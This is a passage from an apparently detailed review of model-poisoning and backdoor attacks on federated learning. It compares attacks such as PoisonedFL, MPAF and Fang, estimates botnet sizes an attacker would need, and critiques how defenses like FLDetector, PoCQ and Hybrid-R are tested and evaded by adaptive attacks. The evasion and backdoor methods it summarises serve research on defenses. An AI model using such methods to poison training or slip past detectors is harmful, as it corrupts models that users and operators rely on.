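Some papers divide by the number of genuine clients instead, which makes the percentage larger.

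| Study | Stated percentage | Fake / genuine clients | Malicious fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gong | 10% | 100 / 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Cao and Gong | 25% | 250 / 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 20% | 240 / 1,200 | 16.7% |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | 20% | 251 / 1,000 | 20.1% |

Cao and Gong's "25%" is therefore the figure to compare with the "20%" of Mozaffari and colleagues. Even at equal fractions, the honest data differs between the two settings, because compromising 200 clients also removes their genuine data from training.

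### MPAF and PoisonedFL: what fake clients need to know

MPAF's fake clients all push the global model toward one poor model. To do this, they need only the current global model, not the server's step size. With plain averaging, 1% fake clients reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. With trimmed mean on the Purchase data, raising the stated percentage of fake clients from 10% to 25% increased the accuracy loss from 32% to 49%, even though Cao and Gong let the server know how many clients were fake.

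PoisonedFL, which Xie and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, also uses only global models. The attacker randomly chooses once whether to push each parameter up or down, and keeps the same directions in every round. It judges from how the global model moves whether the defense is blocking the push, and if so makes the push smaller.

However, PoisonedFL needs more communication than MPAF. Its calculation uses the current global model, the previous one and one from about 50 rounds earlier. The server picks only 10% of clients per round, so a single fake client misses most of these models. Together, the attacker's 240 clients receive almost all of them, since about 24 take part in each round. Sharing the models needs no communication between devices if all the fake clients run on one computer. Separate infected phones would have to send them to each other, which is a form of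 collusion between rounds.

Xie and colleagues deliberately gave five rival attacks more information than their own. A Little Is Enough, Min-Max, Min-Sum, Fang and an optimized version of Fang all had access to every genuine client's updates, and both versions of Fang were also given the aggregation rule. These are some of the error rates on MNIST, in percent.

| Rule | No attack | Fang | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
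|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.14 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 11.27 | 88.73 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.13 | 5.98 | 6.23 | 2.80 | 75.28 |
| FLTrust | 3.43 | 4.00 | 12.56 | 3.43 | 88.65 |
| FLAME | 2.86 | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.72 | 88.59 |

PoisonedFL had the highest error rate in 32 of 40 combinations of dataset and defense, and in six others both it and a rival reduced the model to random guessing or worse. The rivals had more information, so better information can't explain PoisonedFL's wins. One of its two losses was on Purchase with trimmed mean, where its error rate was 53.86% and Fang's was 70.02%. Fang's extra information may have decided that result.

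The supplement to the paper by Xie and colleagues includes a more equal test, in which the competing attacks have no access to genuine updates and use training images reconstructed from the global models of the first 40 rounds. With median aggregation on MNIST, the error rate under Fang falls from 8.43% to 4.71%, the same as with no attack, while PoisonedFL raises it to 86.49%. The test covers only Fang and Min-Max, on the two easiest datasets, but PoisonedFL's lead is very large in every case.

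Two of Xie and colleagues' choices may still have weakened the rival attacks. For A Little Is Enough, they used a shift of 0.74 standard deviations, but the corrected formula gives about 0.25 for 240 malicious clients out of 1,440. They also trained for 6,000 rounds on MNIST. With trimmed mean, Fang's attack did considerable damage for roughly the first 1,000 rounds, but the model then recovered because the attack kept reversing its own direction, so a shorter experiment would have made the attack look much stronger.

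On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, MPAF left the error rate unchanged at about 35%, but PoisonedFL raised it to 90%. Fake clients may therefore have performed poorly against Multi-Krum in *Fake or Compromised?* because of MPAF. With a better attack, the \$250 attacker might not need a compromised client.

### The case for far fewer compromised clients

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al.) argues that the fractions of compromised clients in most experiments are unrealistic for large systems. Gboard has about a billion installations, so compromising 25% of its clients would mean controlling 250 million Android devices. Even the paper's limit of 0.01% for model poisoning would mean controlling 100,000 devices.

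Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about \$25 each and bypass their built-in protections, rent an undetected botnet, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and keep the code working as the target app changes. Someone with that much control over phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone able to compromise a double-digit percentage of clients, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably control the server as well.

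The 0.01% is an expert judgment based on surveys and discussions, not a measurement. The finding that plain averaging survives at this level also depends on the simulation's small rounds. With 50 clients per round, a compromised client appears about once in 200 rounds. One is enough to ruin a plain average. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round, and at that size at least one compromised client would appear in 39% of rounds.

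Even in the paper's own tests, the accuracy losses with plain averaging weren't always small. Accuracy on Purchase fell from 85.4% to 76.4%. For FEMNIST, the paper gives a loss of 10 points in one place and about 2 in another. The paper's case is much stronger for servers that use a robust rule, where 0.01% compromised clients lowered accuracy by at most about one point on all three datasets.

Cao and Gong object that a client picked near the end of training can do serious damage, however rarely this happens. Best-round scoring would miss that damage. They also object that the 0.01% limit doesn't apply to fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients by assumption, because they think a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its client verification before it deploys federated learning.

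### Does an attacker have to coordinate 200,000 devices?

Mouri and colleagues argue that collusion is impractical at scale. In a system with a million clients, collusion among 20% of them would involve 200,000 devices. Keeping these devices in contact requires a command server, which is a single point of failure, and firewalls may detect the traffic. Clients also join and leave unpredictably.

However, only the attackers in the current round have to exchange anything. If the server picks 1,000 clients per round, about 200 of them would be attackers. Not all of them have to share their honest updates, since 20 updates give a good estimate of the average when clients hold similar data. The coordinator would then send one poisoned update to the other attackers. They would have to do this before the round closes, which may be difficult on phones, but it's a much smaller task than synchronizing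 200,000 devices.

An attack in which the compromised clients don't communicate doesn't require fewer infections either. The XFED experiments also mostly use a malicious fraction of 20%, so at this scale the attacker would have to infect 200,000 participating devices.

Mouri and colleagues cite *Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar and colleagues, for the claim that coordination costs make collusion impractical. But the costs listed in that paper are mostly for breaking into devices and keeping control of them, and its attackers are allowed to collude.

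### Testing the numbers against real botnets

Criminals have built botnets of this size from consumer devices. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes the dismantling of a network of more than 1.3 million TV set-top boxes. Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware on purpose and sold access to criminals. It expected that shutting down those criminals' command servers would cut off at least 10 million more devices. Some infected boxes are easy to buy. Krebs (2025), in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, found that a brand of box that relays strangers' internet traffic was sold through Best Buy and Walmart.

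By these numbers, fake and mixed attacks look feasible, but attacks with only compromised clients do not. In a system with a million clients, a fake or mixed attack needs 250,000 devices to make 20% of clients malicious, about a fifth of the XCPE botnet. An attack with only compromised clients would need 20 million devices if 1% of devices run the application, which is more than XCPE and the 10 million other devices combined.

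An attacker still could not control 20% of the clients in a system as large as Gboard. If every XCPE box were a Gboard client, the boxes would make up 0.13% of a billion clients. That is 13 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, but still far below the share that experiments usually assume. The real share would be lower, because TV boxes are unlikely to get typical keyboard use, and there is no sign that these boxes took part in federated learning.

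More generally, if infected devices are no more likely than others to run an application, the malicious fraction of its clients equals the infected fraction of all devices, however popular the application is. To make 20% of the clients malicious, an attacker has to infect 20% of all devices or target the application's users. A dishonest manufacturer could target those users if the application runs mostly on its hardware. The manufacturer would then control many clients without controlling the server. *Back to the Drawing Board* overlooks this possibility in its insider argument.

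The evidence on command servers is mixed. Google's takedown supports Mouri and colleagues, since seizing a few domains can disconnect millions of devices. But Kimwolf, another botnet of Android TV boxes, survived a similar operation in March 2026, when authorities seized its infrastructure. According to *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026), a new version had been running since February and kept its address book on the Ethereum blockchain, where there is no single server to seize.

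Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, recounts that the Kimwolf botnet had infected millions of TV boxes almost overnight and used them to flood websites with traffic. This required central control, but sending every device the same target is easier than collecting model updates from several devices and returning a result within one round. Botnets therefore show that commanding many devices is practical, but they only suggest that pooling updates would be.

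### Can fake clients get in?

Researchers disagree about whether a deployed system would accept fake clients. Mozaffari and colleagues write that an attacker can't add them in large numbers to Gboard or Siri, but might succeed with applications built on third-party code. Xie and colleagues give Google's next-word prediction as an example of a system that simulated phones running on a laptop could join. Mouri and colleagues expect client verification to catch many fakes. All three groups ran simulations, and none tried to register a fake client with a live service.

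Recent evidence is indirect and concerns compromised devices. Krebs reports that Google requires Android manufacturers to pass compatibility and security tests, but that Videostrong got around them by loading its malware just after the owner first switched the device on. Google says it has since fixed this weakness. A device can therefore pass an official check and still be under an attacker's control, but we can't tell from this case whether a simulated phone would pass.

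Verification would probably raise the price of fake clients more than that of compromised ones. A check for genuine hardware blocks simulated phones, so the attacker has to run each fake client on a real device. At \$25 per phone, 251 fake clients would cost \$6,275 instead of almost nothing. Hijacked devices are already genuine hardware, and if they pass the check, the \$250 mix still costs \$250. A check that also detects software tampering could stop all three attacks.

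## Testing defenses against attackers who know them, and attacks against defenses that adapt

A defense can do well in a test because it is strong or because the test is easy. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defenses and found six common pitfalls in how researchers test them.

| Pitfall | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| An easy dataset, MNIST | about 30% |
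| Clients that all hold similar data | about 50% |
| A slow training method, in which each client sends one gradient per round | about 40% |
| No test in the cross-device setting | 76% |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% |
| No accuracy figures for individual clients | 96% |

The 30% figure for MNIST is ambiguous. Khan and colleagues write in the abstract that these papers used only MNIST, but in the main text they give 30% as MNIST's share.

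Of these pitfalls, easy data, similar clients and simple attacks make a defense look better, while slow training makes it look worse because the attacker has more rounds to do damage. Leaving out the cross-device setting can have either effect. Khan and colleagues ran Fang's attack on a text dataset with about 300,000 clients, 50 of them per round, and it had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. But some defenses need a history of every client's updates, which a server can't collect from phones that rarely take part.

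### Three defenses tested again

Khan and colleagues retested three defenses, including trimmed mean, mostly with 20% of clients malicious. Fang's attack lowered trimmed mean's accuracy only from 98% to 96% on MNIST, but the drop reached 50% on CIFAR10.

The way researchers divide data among clients also affects how damaging an attack appears. On Fashion-MNIST, Khan and colleagues compared two common methods of giving clients dissimilar data. With the method from Fang's paper, where groups of clients share the same mix of classes, accuracy under attack was 75% at the most uneven setting. With a random split that also varies how much data each client has, it was 59%, even though accuracy without an attack was slightly higher than with Fang's method (86% against 84%). The tailored attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who also co-wrote this study, reduced accuracy on the random split from 59%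 to 51%.

FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. Once the server has identified the attackers, the server repeats the training without them, but estimates most of the honest updates from stored records to spare clients the work. On MNIST, FedRecover raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. It fell 11 points short of the original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR10.

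Khan and colleagues also compared FedRecover with retraining from scratch, allowing both the same amount of communication with clients. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% and retraining reached about 80%. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes of stored updates for a slow MNIST run.

The third defense, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from recent changes in the global model. It then removes the clients whose updates differ most from the predictions. Khan and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against it, in which a malicious client sends the predicted update plus a harmful change about as large as an ordinary prediction error. The table gives the share of attackers FLDetector missed, then the share of honest clients it removed.

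| Local training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient per round | 100% / 45% | 30% / 62% | 33% / 35% | 100% / 0% |
| Longer training | 100% / 1% | 100% / 6% | 67% / 17% | 100% / 0% |

In the top left cell, the defense helps the attacker. It removes 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones, which raises the malicious share of clients from 20% to 31%.

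These figures measure whether the attackers escaped detection, not how much they damaged the model. The attack formula also averages the prediction errors over all clients, so a malicious client working alone would need a substitute for that average.

### Separating two kinds of knowledge

The attacker in these tests knew the defense and, by default, also saw the honest updates. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) varied these two kinds of knowledge separately in a backdoor attack. In MDAM, one of the defenses they attacked, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, called its momentum. If the server expects $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, it averages the $n-f$ submissions that lie closest together.

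These are the backdoor success rates on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of clients malicious.

| | Honest gradients known | Honest gradients unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule known | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Aggregation rule unknown | 0.61 | 0.45 |

In this test, knowing the rule and seeing the honest gradients each help the attacker more when combined with the other. Knowing the rule adds 0.38 if the attacker sees the honest gradients and 0.23 if it doesn't. Seeing the honest gradients adds 0.31 if the attacker knows the rule and 0.16 if it doesn't.

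Attackers who know the rule can deviate further because they have to stay close to fewer honest clients. With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, the server keeps 40 submissions. The attackers want it to keep their ten and any 30 of the 40 honest ones, so they only have to stay close to 30 honest clients. An attacker who doesn't know the rule, to be safe, stays close to all 40.

The differences between rows depend on the quality of each attack as well as the attacker's knowledge, because Yang and colleagues wrote a different attack for each row. A better attack for the bottom row would make knowledge of the rule look less valuable.

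DBA, the older attack in the comparison, splits the backdoor trigger into parts and gives each attacker one, and its success rate was 0.01. The fairest figure to compare with this is 0.45, since DBA uses neither the rule nor the honest gradients. The comparison is still unequal, because attackers in all four cells may collude, and those who can't see honest clients' gradients average the ones they compute from their own clean data. The design therefore doesn't measure how much attackers gain from communicating, and neither did the older tests of full and partial knowledge. Measuring this would require adding the two-by-two collusion test that XFED lacked.

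The clear ordering in the four cells is not typical of the paper's results.

| Defense, data and malicious fraction | Both known | Only gradients known | Only rule known | Neither known | DBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAM, Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| MDAM, Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MDAM without momentum, Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
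| MDAM, CIFAR10, 20% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| FLAME, Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

Knowledge makes no difference when the attack would fail or succeed without it. Yang and colleagues tested attacks against FLAME on 12 combinations of dataset and malicious fraction. The average success rate was 0.81 for attackers who knew both the honest gradients and the rule, 0.75 for those who knew only the gradients, 0.77 for those who knew only the rule, and 0.64 for those who knew neither. The two kinds of knowledge partly replace each other in these tests, since knowing the rule adds 0.13 for an attacker who can't see the honest gradients but only 0.06 for one who can.

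Yang and colleagues also attacked FLDetector, using only the version of their attack that requires no knowledge of the rule or the honest gradients. With 20% of clients malicious, the backdoor success rate was 1.00 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.84 on CIFAR10 and 0.73 on FEMNIST. So although Khan and colleagues designed their attack specifically for FLDetector, an attacker may not need to know about FLDetector to get past it.

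### How much information to give the attacker

Researchers who propose a defense should test it against the strongest attacker they can. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, did so for a decentralized system, in which clients exchange updates directly instead of through a server. Committees of four to six clients judge each update by comparing its length in each layer of the network, and its direction, with those of the other updates they hold. No client sees all the updates in a round, but when Abed and colleagues tested the A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Fang attacks, they gave the attackers every honest update, which they call "a deliberate concession".

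Giving attackers more information than they would have under the protocol makes a defense's success more convincing but its failure harder to interpret. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, and dissimilar data, PoCQ rejected none of the updates from A Little Is Enough. We can't tell how well it would detect the attack if the attackers had only what they could see under the protocol. The attack did little harm in any case, with accuracy at 76.7%, compared with 77.6% without an attack.

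An attack can have more information without being adaptive. A Little Is Enough and Min-Max predate PoCQ and don't use its limits, which allow each layer of an update to be up to 2.5 times as long as the same layer of the committee's reference. An attacker who designed updates to fit within those limits would be a harder test of PoCQ.

Abed and colleagues were also generous to some of the competing defenses. They gave Krum and trimmed mean all the updates and the true number of attackers. They also compared PoCQ's detection with that of two decentralized systems, VBFL and LBFL. When clients had dissimilar data, both systems rejected nearly every honest update at their published settings, so Abed and colleagues loosened the settings until training could continue. They kept the published settings for clients with similar data.

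This choice may affect the main result. PoCQ's precision (the share of rejected updates that were malicious) was 49% higher than the best rival's on dissimilar data, but 206% higher on similar data, where the rivals had not been retuned. Without any attack, VBFL wrongly rejected 40% of honest updates on similar data, which is the easier case, and only 10% on dissimilar data. Looser settings might have helped VBFL on similar data too.

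A paper that proposes an attack may assume a powerful attacker, but it shouldn't give its own attack information that it denies to the others. Yang and colleagues handled this well in a test of centered clipping, a defense that shortens updates above a set length. They gave A Little Is Enough and Fang the honest gradients and ran their own attack both with and without them. With the server's length limit set to 10, their attack did more damage than the other two in all 12 combinations of dataset and fraction of malicious clients, even without the honest gradients. But it used the exact limit, which A Little Is Enough doesn't.

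*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) sorts defenses into three types, according to whether the defense excludes suspicious updates, reduces their weight or does so gradually, and uses a different attack procedure for each type. An attacker has to know something about the defense to pick the matching procedure. Several of the attacks used for comparison, including A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum, don't use such knowledge. If the procedure always matched the defense, a fair comparison would also need rival attacks tailored to the defense.

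Their test covers plain averaging and 12 defenses on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is unusually broad. But they define "attack success rate" as 1 minus the accuracy under attack, which is just the error rate. If a model reaches 70% accuracy without any attackers, the attack success rate is already 30%.

### Servers that switch rules

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, propose a server that applies several aggregation rules to the updates it receives. In Hybrid-R, the server tests each resulting model on 100 examples of its own and keeps the one with the lowest loss, a measure of prediction error. Hybrid-NR needs no examples and instead filters the rules' results with FreqFed, the defense that looks for unusual frequency patterns.

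Yue and colleagues let the attackers adapt too. In some tests, half the attackers ran one attack and half ran another. In others, they all switched attacks between rounds. FreqFed withstood Neurotoxin and an attack that reverses the average honest update when each ran alone, but failed when attackers combined them. Both hybrid versions held up much better. But against a defense called Balance, Neurotoxin alone did more damage than either of the two combinations tested.

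Hybrid-R has an advantage over most of its rivals because it has 100 clean examples and they have none. The comparison with Balance is more equal, because Balance also uses a reference dataset and Yue and colleagues gave it the same 100 examples. With so few examples, the server's choice is uncertain. If a model is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Testing every rule on the same examples reduces the noise, but small differences would still be hard to detect. The server also can't tell from clean examples whether a model contains a backdoor.

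Yue and colleagues then designed an attack, TrapSetter, against their own defense. It searches for a model close to the expected one that performs as badly as possible on the attackers' data. Under Hybrid-R, with 30% to 50% of clients malicious, its impact was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than other attacks'. Those attacks were not designed for a hybrid defense, so part of the difference may come from TrapSetter's adaptation to the defense. Yue and colleagues note that an older attack may do more damage than TrapSetter when the server uses Krum or trimmed mean.

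Switching rules also makes a defense slower for an attacker to simulate. On CIFAR-10, Hybrid-R took 1.33 seconds to run and Krum took 0.30. A study that gives every attack the same number of trials therefore gives attacks on Hybrid-R more computing time than attacks on Krum.

### Thresholds that follow the updates

A server can also keep one rule and let its threshold depend on the updates it receives, as FLAME does. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, a benchmark of backdoors in decentralized learning, include such a defense, called ABALANCE. Each client measures how far its neighbors' models are from its own and accepts those within a distance

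$$\tau_t = \frac{\min(\text{median} + \sigma,\ \tau_{t-1})}{1 + \gamma\,\sigma\,\lambda(t)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the median absolute deviation of the distances, $\tau_{t-1}$ is the previous round's threshold, $\gamma$ is a fixed setting and $\lambda(t)$ depends on the round. Under this formula, the threshold never rises.

Bouchiha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rules and their settings but not the network of connections between clients. To predict ABALANCE's threshold, the attacker also needs the distances a particular client will measure, which depend on neighbors the attacker may not be able to see. When a defense adapts, saying that the attacker "knows the defense" is therefore not enough, and a paper should specify whether the attacker knows the formula, the current value it produces, or both.

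Attackers can shift an adaptive threshold as well as stay within it, because their own updates go into the median used to set it. The formula for ABALANCE prevents attackers from widening the threshold over time, but not from tightening it, which could exclude honest clients with unusual data. A test that measures only whether the defense accepts poisoned updates would miss that harm.

### Checks drawn after submission

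A defense can use randomness to stop attackers from preparing for a particular check. According to Yue and colleagues, the server in DnC, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defense, picks a random subset of the model's parameters and looks for outliers only there. SPP, Wang and colleagues' defense, also uses a random subset.

The benefit of checking randomly chosen parameters depends on how the attack is spread over the model. Suppose the server checks 1,000 of them. If an attacker alters 1% of the model, the chance that the sample misses every altered parameter is about $0.99^{1000}$, or 0.004%. If the attacker alters only 0.01%, the chance is about 90%. An attack that shifts every parameter slightly, such as A Little Is Enough, looks much the same in any large sample, so the attacker doesn't need to know which parameters the server will pick.

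In a fair test of a random check, the attacker knows how the check works but not which random values the server will draw. It is easy to get this wrong in a simulation. If the attacker's copy of the defense uses the server's random seed, the attacker practices against the exact check it will face, and if the copy leaves out the random step, the attacker is weaker than a real one would be.

### Who moves last

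The order in which the attacker and defender choose can matter as much as what they know. In this invented example, the server chooses between two aggregation rules and the attacker chooses between two attacks. Each cell gives the attack impact in percentage points.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Attack 2 | 10 | 30 |

If the server chooses first, it picks rule B, the attacker responds with attack 2, and the impact is 30 points. If the attacker chooses first, it picks attack 2, the server responds with rule A, and the impact is 10 points. If neither sees the other's choice, the server does best to pick rule A with probability $5/11$ and rule B otherwise. Each attack then has an expected impact of about 21 points.

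The same rules and attacks can therefore support a claimed loss of 10, 21 or 30 points. Most tests of adaptive attacks against fixed defenses let the attacker move last. Hybrid-R lets the server move last, which partly explains its good results. A deployed server would have the same advantage if it could also move last and could tell which rule works best. In the example, a server that always guessed wrong would lose the full 30 or 40 points.

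In each round of PoCQ, every client publishes a cryptographic hash of its update before any client shows its update to the committees. The hash fixes the update without revealing it, so attackers can't adjust their updates to the honest ones from the same round, as Min-Max with full knowledge does. They can still collude by pooling their own honest updates before they publish the hashes.

This procedure may have a gap, because each client publishes the length of its update in each layer along with the hash. Unless the system hides these lengths until every client has committed, an attacker who commits last can use them to judge how long its own update may be.

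PoCQ also fixes the committees before clients submit anything, and every client can work out who will judge it. This stops anyone from choosing a friendly committee later, but attackers can learn in advance whether accomplices will be among their judges. Drawing the committees after all clients have committed their hashes would prevent this, provided the last client to commit couldn't influence the draw.

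Yang and colleagues tuned their attacks to defenses that other researchers had already published, so the attacker moved last and the defenses could not adapt. Against seven older aggregation rules, their attack did about as well as the one by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. A defender who could respond to the new attack might recover some of the loss.

### Who may retune, and how often

Researchers who can try several settings and report the best have an advantage over those who get one attempt. Yang and colleagues' test of centered clipping shows how large that advantage can be. The attack needs a value for the server's length limit, and an attacker who doesn't know the limit has to guess it. Yang and colleagues tried five guesses. Below is the accuracy that remained on Fashion-MNIST for each guess when 20% of clients were malicious, the true limit was 10 and the attackers saw the honest gradients.

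| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Fang | 49% |
| Yang and colleagues, guess of 0.1 | 83% |
| Guess of 1 | 76% |
| Guess of 10, the true limit | 40% |
| Guess of 100 | 11% |
| Guess of 1,000 | 10% |

The new attack beats Fang by 9 points with the true limit and by 39 points with the best of the five guesses. The server shortens long updates instead of rejecting them, so too high a guess does no harm here, and Yang and colleagues advise attackers to guess high. But with 10% of clients malicious, a guess of 1,000 left accuracy at 65%, while the true limit lowered it to 58%. The best guess therefore varies, and an attacker with five attempts still has an advantage.

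Trying more settings makes an attack look stronger even when the settings make no difference. Measured impact varies by chance, so the best of several equally good settings will look stronger than it really is.

| Settings tried | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 50 | 6.7 points |

Researchers can correct the exaggeration by using separate random seeds for tuning and for the final results, as *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* did, but that doesn't make the tuning equal. An attack tuned over 50 attempts will usually still have a better setting than one tuned with a single attempt.

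Giving every attack the same number of attempts is a good start, but attacks have different numbers of settings. Five attempts cover one setting with five possible values, while three such settings have 125 combinations. Random search makes the budgets easier to compare. If researchers draw $K$ combinations at random from the range they consider, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% is

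$$1 - 0.95^K,$$

however many settings there are. With 20 draws it is 64%, and with 59 it is 95%. The range still matters, since an attack whose range contains mostly sensible values starts with an advantage.

Researchers should also count tuning attempts separately from the search an attack carries out within a round, which is part of its running time. A tuning attempt usually takes a whole training run. If one attack needs ten times as much computation per run as another, researchers have to choose between giving them the same number of runs and giving them the same computing time.

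Attackers can't tune on the real system as freely as researchers can in a simulation, because they can't restart a company's training 20 times and check its test accuracy after each run. A realistic attacker tunes on a simulated system with its own data, and the results may not carry over to the real system. TrapSetter is partly realistic in this way because it evaluates candidate models on data the attackers hold, but Yue and colleagues assume that attackers can access every client's data.

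The defender needs a tuning budget too. When Khan and colleagues retested FedRecover on Fashion-MNIST, they couldn't reach the published accuracy with the published learning rate, so they used one ten times as high. Otherwise, their baseline for the attack would have been a badly trained model. But a defender who tunes against the same attacks that appear in the final results gets an unrealistic advantage, since a real server doesn't know which attack is coming. Researchers can avoid this by tuning the defense on some attacks and testing it on others. An adaptive attacker then gets its attempts after the defender has fixed the settings or, if the defense adapts during training, the formula it uses to adapt.
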